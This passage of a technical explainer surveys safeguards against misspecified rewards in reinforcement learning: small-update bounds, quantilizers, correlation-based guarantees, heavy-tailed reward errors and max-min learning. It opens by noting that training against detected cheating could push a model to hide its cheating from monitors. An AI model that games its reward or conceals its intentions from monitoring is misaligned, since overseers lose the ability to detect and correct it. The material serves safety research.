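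Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects would change the stated reward, and a model could then raise its return by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better. METR welcomes OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning because this reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. METR also says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It believes an ordinary evaluation before release could not rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

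## What small updates guarantee about harms left out of the reward

The no-worsening guarantee gives no protection against harms that the reward leaves out. But the algorithms behind that guarantee also keep each new policy close to the last one, which gives some protection against those harms, because a policy that almost always acts like the previous one can't do much more damage of any kind.

### A limit on every bounded harm

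Suppose each step has a hidden cost between 0 and 1 that the algorithm never observes. Let H(π) be the expected discounted sum of this cost under policy π, and let the old and new policies be within total variation distance D of each other in every state. As in the proof behind TRPO, we can run both policies on the same random numbers, so that they choose different actions with probability at most D in any state they share.

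Number the steps from 0. Once the policies have acted at step t, they have had t + 1 chances to disagree, so the probability that they have disagreed at all is at most (t + 1)D. If they have always agreed, their hidden costs at that step are equal. Otherwise the costs differ by at most 1. Discounting and summing gives

|H(π′) − H(π)| ≤ D(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = D/(1 − γ)²

The derivation uses neither the reward nor the advantages, so its limit applies to any harm of at most 1 per step, such as broken vases or frightened visitors. If a single step can cause up to 1,000 units of harm, the limit is 1,000 times larger.

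The average distance over the states that the old policy visits can replace D, because the first disagreement always happens in one of those states. An algorithm can estimate this average from its data, but not the maximum. Li and colleagues prove that a small average KL divergence does not limit the maximum.

In long tasks, the limit is informative only for very small updates. With γ = 0.99, the total hidden cost lies between 0 and 100, and an update with D = 0.0001 can change it by at most 1. TRPO's usual cap of 0.01 on the average KL divergence allows an average distance D of about 0.07. The limit is then 707, which rules nothing out because the total hidden cost can never change by more than 100.

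For a single update, designers can assume that the old policy is safe by some margin and that the damage possible in any one time step is limited, instead of assuming that dangerous behavior lowers the return.

### How the limit accumulates

The limit applies to each update separately, so the combined limit over k updates is kD/(1 − γ)². In the example with γ = 0.99 and D = 0.0001, the combined limit no longer rules anything out after 100 updates.

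The delivery robot with a stated penalty of 5 drifts in this way. If each update can raise p, the probability of taking the lobby, by at most 0.01, then any hidden cost of at most 1 per delivery can rise by at most 0.01 per update. The collision rate rises by only 0.001 per update, but it reaches the designers' limit after 20 updates and five times that limit after 100.

The limit on each update still gives people time to notice harm. If the robot starts without collisions, the limit alone keeps any such harm at or below 0.02 for the first two updates, so designers could inspect the robot after every second update. An inspection can reveal a harm that nobody anticipated, but only if somebody can observe it.

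Smaller updates do not make the stated reward more trustworthy. The gap between the intended and stated rewards is itself a quantity that one update can change only a little. If this gap varies by at most b across states and actions, then

J_int(π′) − J_int(π) ≥ J(π′) − J(π) − bD/(1 − γ)²

With an intended penalty of 20, the gap is 0 in the corridor and −1.5 in the lobby, so b = 1.5. The robot makes one decision per run, which removes the factor of 1/(1 − γ)². An update of 0.01 therefore changes the intended return by at least 0.005 − 0.015 = −0.01, which equals the actual change. Halving the update halves both terms, so the result is still negative. But the surrogate's error shrinks with the square of the update, so small steps can make it negligible.

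### Staying near a fixed policy

Designers can stop the drift by measuring distance from a fixed policy they trust instead of from the latest one. If the robot must keep p within 0.1 of "always corridor", its collision rate cannot exceed 0.01, however many updates it makes. The no-worsening guarantee still holds inside such a region because the current policy is always one of the candidates.

The drawback is that the robot can learn less. Its average delivery value can't exceed 1.1, although the collision limit would allow 1.2. The trade-off is much worse in longer tasks, because the limit on hidden costs applies equally to rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a region that limits the rise in hidden cost to 1 also limits the rise in return to 1, out of a possible 100.

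Total variation distance is also a crude measure of risk. The region around "always corridor" lets the robot make a tenth of its deliveries by a route that the trusted policy never uses.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability under its base distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper that her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in 2015. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people choose each one, ranks the actions by stated reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the action with the highest stated reward among those with nonzero probability.

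A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action. For any nonnegative cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's. Unlike the limit based on total variation distance, this limit doesn't require a ceiling on the damage a single action can do.

Suppose human couriers take the lobby on 4% of deliveries and the corridor on the rest, so their collision rate is 0.004. With the flawed penalty of 5, the lobby scores higher. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps all the lobby trips and fills the rest of its top tenth with corridor trips. It therefore takes the lobby on 40% of deliveries, and its collision rate is 0.04, exactly ten times the couriers'. With q = 0.2, the rate is 0.02, which meets the designers' limit. The designers could have found this q by dividing the couriers' collision rate of 0.004 by the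 limit of 0.02, without knowing which route causes the collisions.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the intended reward into the stated reward and a hidden part. The only evidence about the hidden part is that the demonstrations lose at most k from it on average. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer loses at most k/q from it. No other method gives a better guarantee, because any policy that takes some action 1/q times as often as the demonstrators could lose k/q if all the hidden harm lies in that action. Among policies with the same largest ratio, the quantilizer earns the highest stated reward.

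Hidden benefits weaken this result. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to c, the worst loss becomes k/q + c(1 − q)/q. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the loss is at most 1 when c = 0 but could be 10 when c = 1. The bound is weaker because the demonstrators may do a lot of harm that hidden benefits offset, and the quantilizer could keep the harm without the benefits. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

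Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, but the intended objective was to stay up and travel far. In all three tasks, agents that maximised the stated reward did badly on the intended objective, and quantilizers did better. Compared with imitation, the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task for which the theorem gave a guarantee. The guarantee did not strictly cover the trained networks, because they only approximated true quantilizers.

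MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.5 can make a sequence of ten actions up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as under the base distribution. Ranking whole policies instead of single actions avoids this, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for a multi-step version. Training a quantilizer in practice is harder, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem.

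Designers who use a quantilizer have to assume that the reference does little hidden harm in total and that hidden benefits do not conceal that harm, but they do not have to assume that the reward is right.

### Rewards that are right on familiar behaviour

A quantilizer's guarantee doesn't depend on whether the stated reward is any good. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a guarantee of improvement by assuming that the reward is partly right: the stated and intended rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In the traffic task, for example, higher average speed means shorter commutes in ordinary driving, and the correlation breaks down only when the agent does something drivers rarely do, such as blocking the ramp.

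They measure how far a policy departs from familiar behaviour by its visit counts, scaled to add up to 1. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average, over what the new policy does, of

(new frequency / base frequency) − 1

Let σ and σ_int be the standard deviations of the stated and intended rewards under the base policy π_b, and let J and J_int be average rewards per step, with discounting. Then

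[J_int(π) − J_int(π_b)]/σ_int ≥ (1/r) · {[J(π) − J(π_b)]/σ − √((1 − r²)χ²)}

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The stated reward then equals r times the intended reward plus an error with variance 1 − r². The error averages zero under the base policy, and a change in visit frequencies can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any gain in the stated reward beyond this bound must come from a gain in the intended reward.

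For example, in the earlier log, the robot took the corridor on 85% of deliveries, the lobby on 12% and the express route on 3%. With a stated penalty of 20 and an intended penalty of 50, r is about 0.61.

| New policy | Change in stated return | Guaranteed change in intended return | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor 93%, lobby 0.5%, express 6.5% | +0.15 | At least +0.19 | +0.34 |
| Always express | +1.09 | At least −3.6 | −2.9 |

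The guarantee covers the modest change but not the policy with the highest stated return. If the robot can choose only between the corridor and the lobby, a stated penalty of 5 and an intended penalty of 20 rank the two routes in opposite orders. The correlation is then −1, so the theorem does not apply.

The theorem compares each policy with the base policy, not with its predecessor. The intended return can therefore fall between updates as long as it stays above the floor. Designers also need to know r, or at least a lower bound on it. They could estimate r by having people judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour, which is easier than judging everything an agent might do. But the estimate can miss harms that the judges overlook.

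Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with the usual one, which limits the KL divergence between action probabilities. The table shows the median intended return over five runs (higher is better), with each penalty at its best strength.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
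| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The insulin task shows why similar action probabilities can be misleading. The stated reward penalized insulin use, so the agent learned to give slightly smaller doses. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in visit frequencies is based directly on that drift.

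The theorem does not strictly cover these experiments, because a neural network estimated the divergence and PPO trained the policy. Choosing the best strength also required the intended reward, which designers would not normally have.

### KL penalties and extreme errors

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model from the reward. They hope the reward model's errors stay small on familiar text. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail even when the divergence is almost zero.

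The result depends on the tail of the reward model's error, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average stated reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. That policy gives extremely high-scoring responses slightly more often and otherwise behaves as before.

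The table shows this calculation for two error distributions. In each row, errors above a threshold t occur with probability 1/t under the new policy.

| Base probability of an error above x | Threshold t | Gain in stated reward | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ (heavy-tailed) | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 1/x³ (heavy-tailed) | 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |
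| e⁻ˣ (light-tailed) | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.99 | About 10⁴²⁸ |

When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the same gain in stated reward requires less KL divergence as the errors become more extreme. The intended return hardly changes, because almost all the responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, an outcome in which the stated reward is enormous but the model is no more useful than the one it started from.

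The limit on bounded harms still holds here. A KL divergence of 0.013 keeps the total variation distance below about 0.081, so the share of responses with any particular harmful property can rise by at most 8.1 percentage points. But if the harm is heavy-tailed, the construction works with damage in place of reward. A policy could add 1.5 to the average damage by causing a disaster in one response out of 1,000, again at a KL divergence of 0.013.

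The last column shows that the χ² divergence would detect these policies, at least when the errors have finite variance. A quantilizer would exclude them too, because the policy in the first row makes extreme responses a million times as likely as before.

Current reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, whose scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 but raise the average score by less than 0.03. They did not search every possible text, and future reward models may behave differently.

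Light tails are not enough either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the intended return grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and also independent of a response's true quality, which must itself have no upper limit. They think independence fails in practice, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline under optimisation. For example, suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses with a quality between −1 and 1. If those errors are large enough, selecting for ever higher scores mostly selects these mediocre responses. (The paper gives the limit of their average quality as 0, but its formulas imply 1.)

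Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails but can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one if both fell below the range.

### When the reference policy is unsafe

Each of these guarantees compares the agent with its reference, so a harmful reference weakens all of them. If the couriers took the lobby on 30% of deliveries, their collision rate would be 0.03, and even perfect imitation would exceed the limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 and the flawed penalty of 5 would take the lobby 60% of the time, doubling the collision rate to 0.06. The floor in *Correlated Proxies* would not help, because it guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the old one.

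A fixed region can prevent an agent from becoming safe. Suppose the stated penalty is 20, which correctly favours the corridor, but the robot must keep p within 0.05 of the couriers' value of 0.3. Its collision rate then never falls below 0.025. Without the region, the same updates would lead it back to the corridor.

Rare harms are especially hard to rule out. If a reference policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will usually miss it. A quantilizer based on that policy with q = 0.01 could cause a disaster as often as once in 100 runs.

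### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Designers can also use a trusted policy as evidence about the reward without having to imitate it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, assume that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, with unknown weights. They keep every set of weights under which an expert's policy comes within ε of the best possible return. The agent then looks for

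the policy π that maximises the smallest J_w(π) over all remaining weights w

where J_w is the return under weights w. This is a max-min problem. If the true weights are in the set, the policy's intended return can't be lower than this worst case.

In their example, an agent chooses between two routes, and the reward is one of two functions or a mixture of them.

| Route | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 | Worst case |
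|---|---|---|---|
| Top (the expert's choice) | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With ε = 25, reward 2 is plausible because the expert's return under it is only 20 below the best possible. The max-min agent therefore takes the bottom route. If the designers trusted the expert completely and set ε = 0, only mixtures with at least two-thirds of reward 1 would remain plausible. The top route would then always earn at least 90, so the agent would have no reason to leave it.

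A max-min policy can still be worse than the expert's. If reward 1 is the true reward, switching to the bottom route lowers the intended return from 100 to 90. Maximising the smallest gain over the expert would be better for the safety argument. The maximum is never negative, because the expert's policy is always a candidate, with a gain of zero. In this example, the agent would stay on the top route. Apprenticeship learning, which Huang and colleagues discuss as a contrast, similarly requires the agent to do at least as well as the expert under every basic reward.

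Huang and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find the exact max-min policy by repeatedly calling an ordinary reinforcement-learning solver. A faster method has an error at most proportional to 1/√T after T rounds. Evidence from several experts narrows the set of plausible rewards, even if they worked in different environments. A feature that no expert has encountered can have any weight between −1 and 1, so the agent assumes the worst case, in which the feature is harmful, and tends to avoid it.

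Later work describes the possible errors in the reward directly. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) for rewards that differ from the true one by at most a fixed constant. If the error at every state and action can independently be as large as c, the worst case subtracts c from every step of every policy. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so max-min learning chooses the same policy as ordinary maximisation. Laidlaw and colleagues object to the fixed constant because, in many realistic cases, the stated reward is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states. Gadot and colleagues (2024) study errors that are linked across states, and use a penalty on visit frequencies. If the total error is limited, an agent that spreads out its visits can lose less from a large error in one place.

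Max-min learning assumes that the true reward is somewhere in the set, rather than that a single specified reward is right. A larger set is more likely to contain the true reward but also makes the agent more cautious. If the delivery robot's designers know only that the collision penalty should be between 5 and 50, the worst case is always 50, and the robot stays in the corridor. But if they don't list collisions among the features, every reward in the set ignores them, and max-min learning will still send the robot through the lobby.
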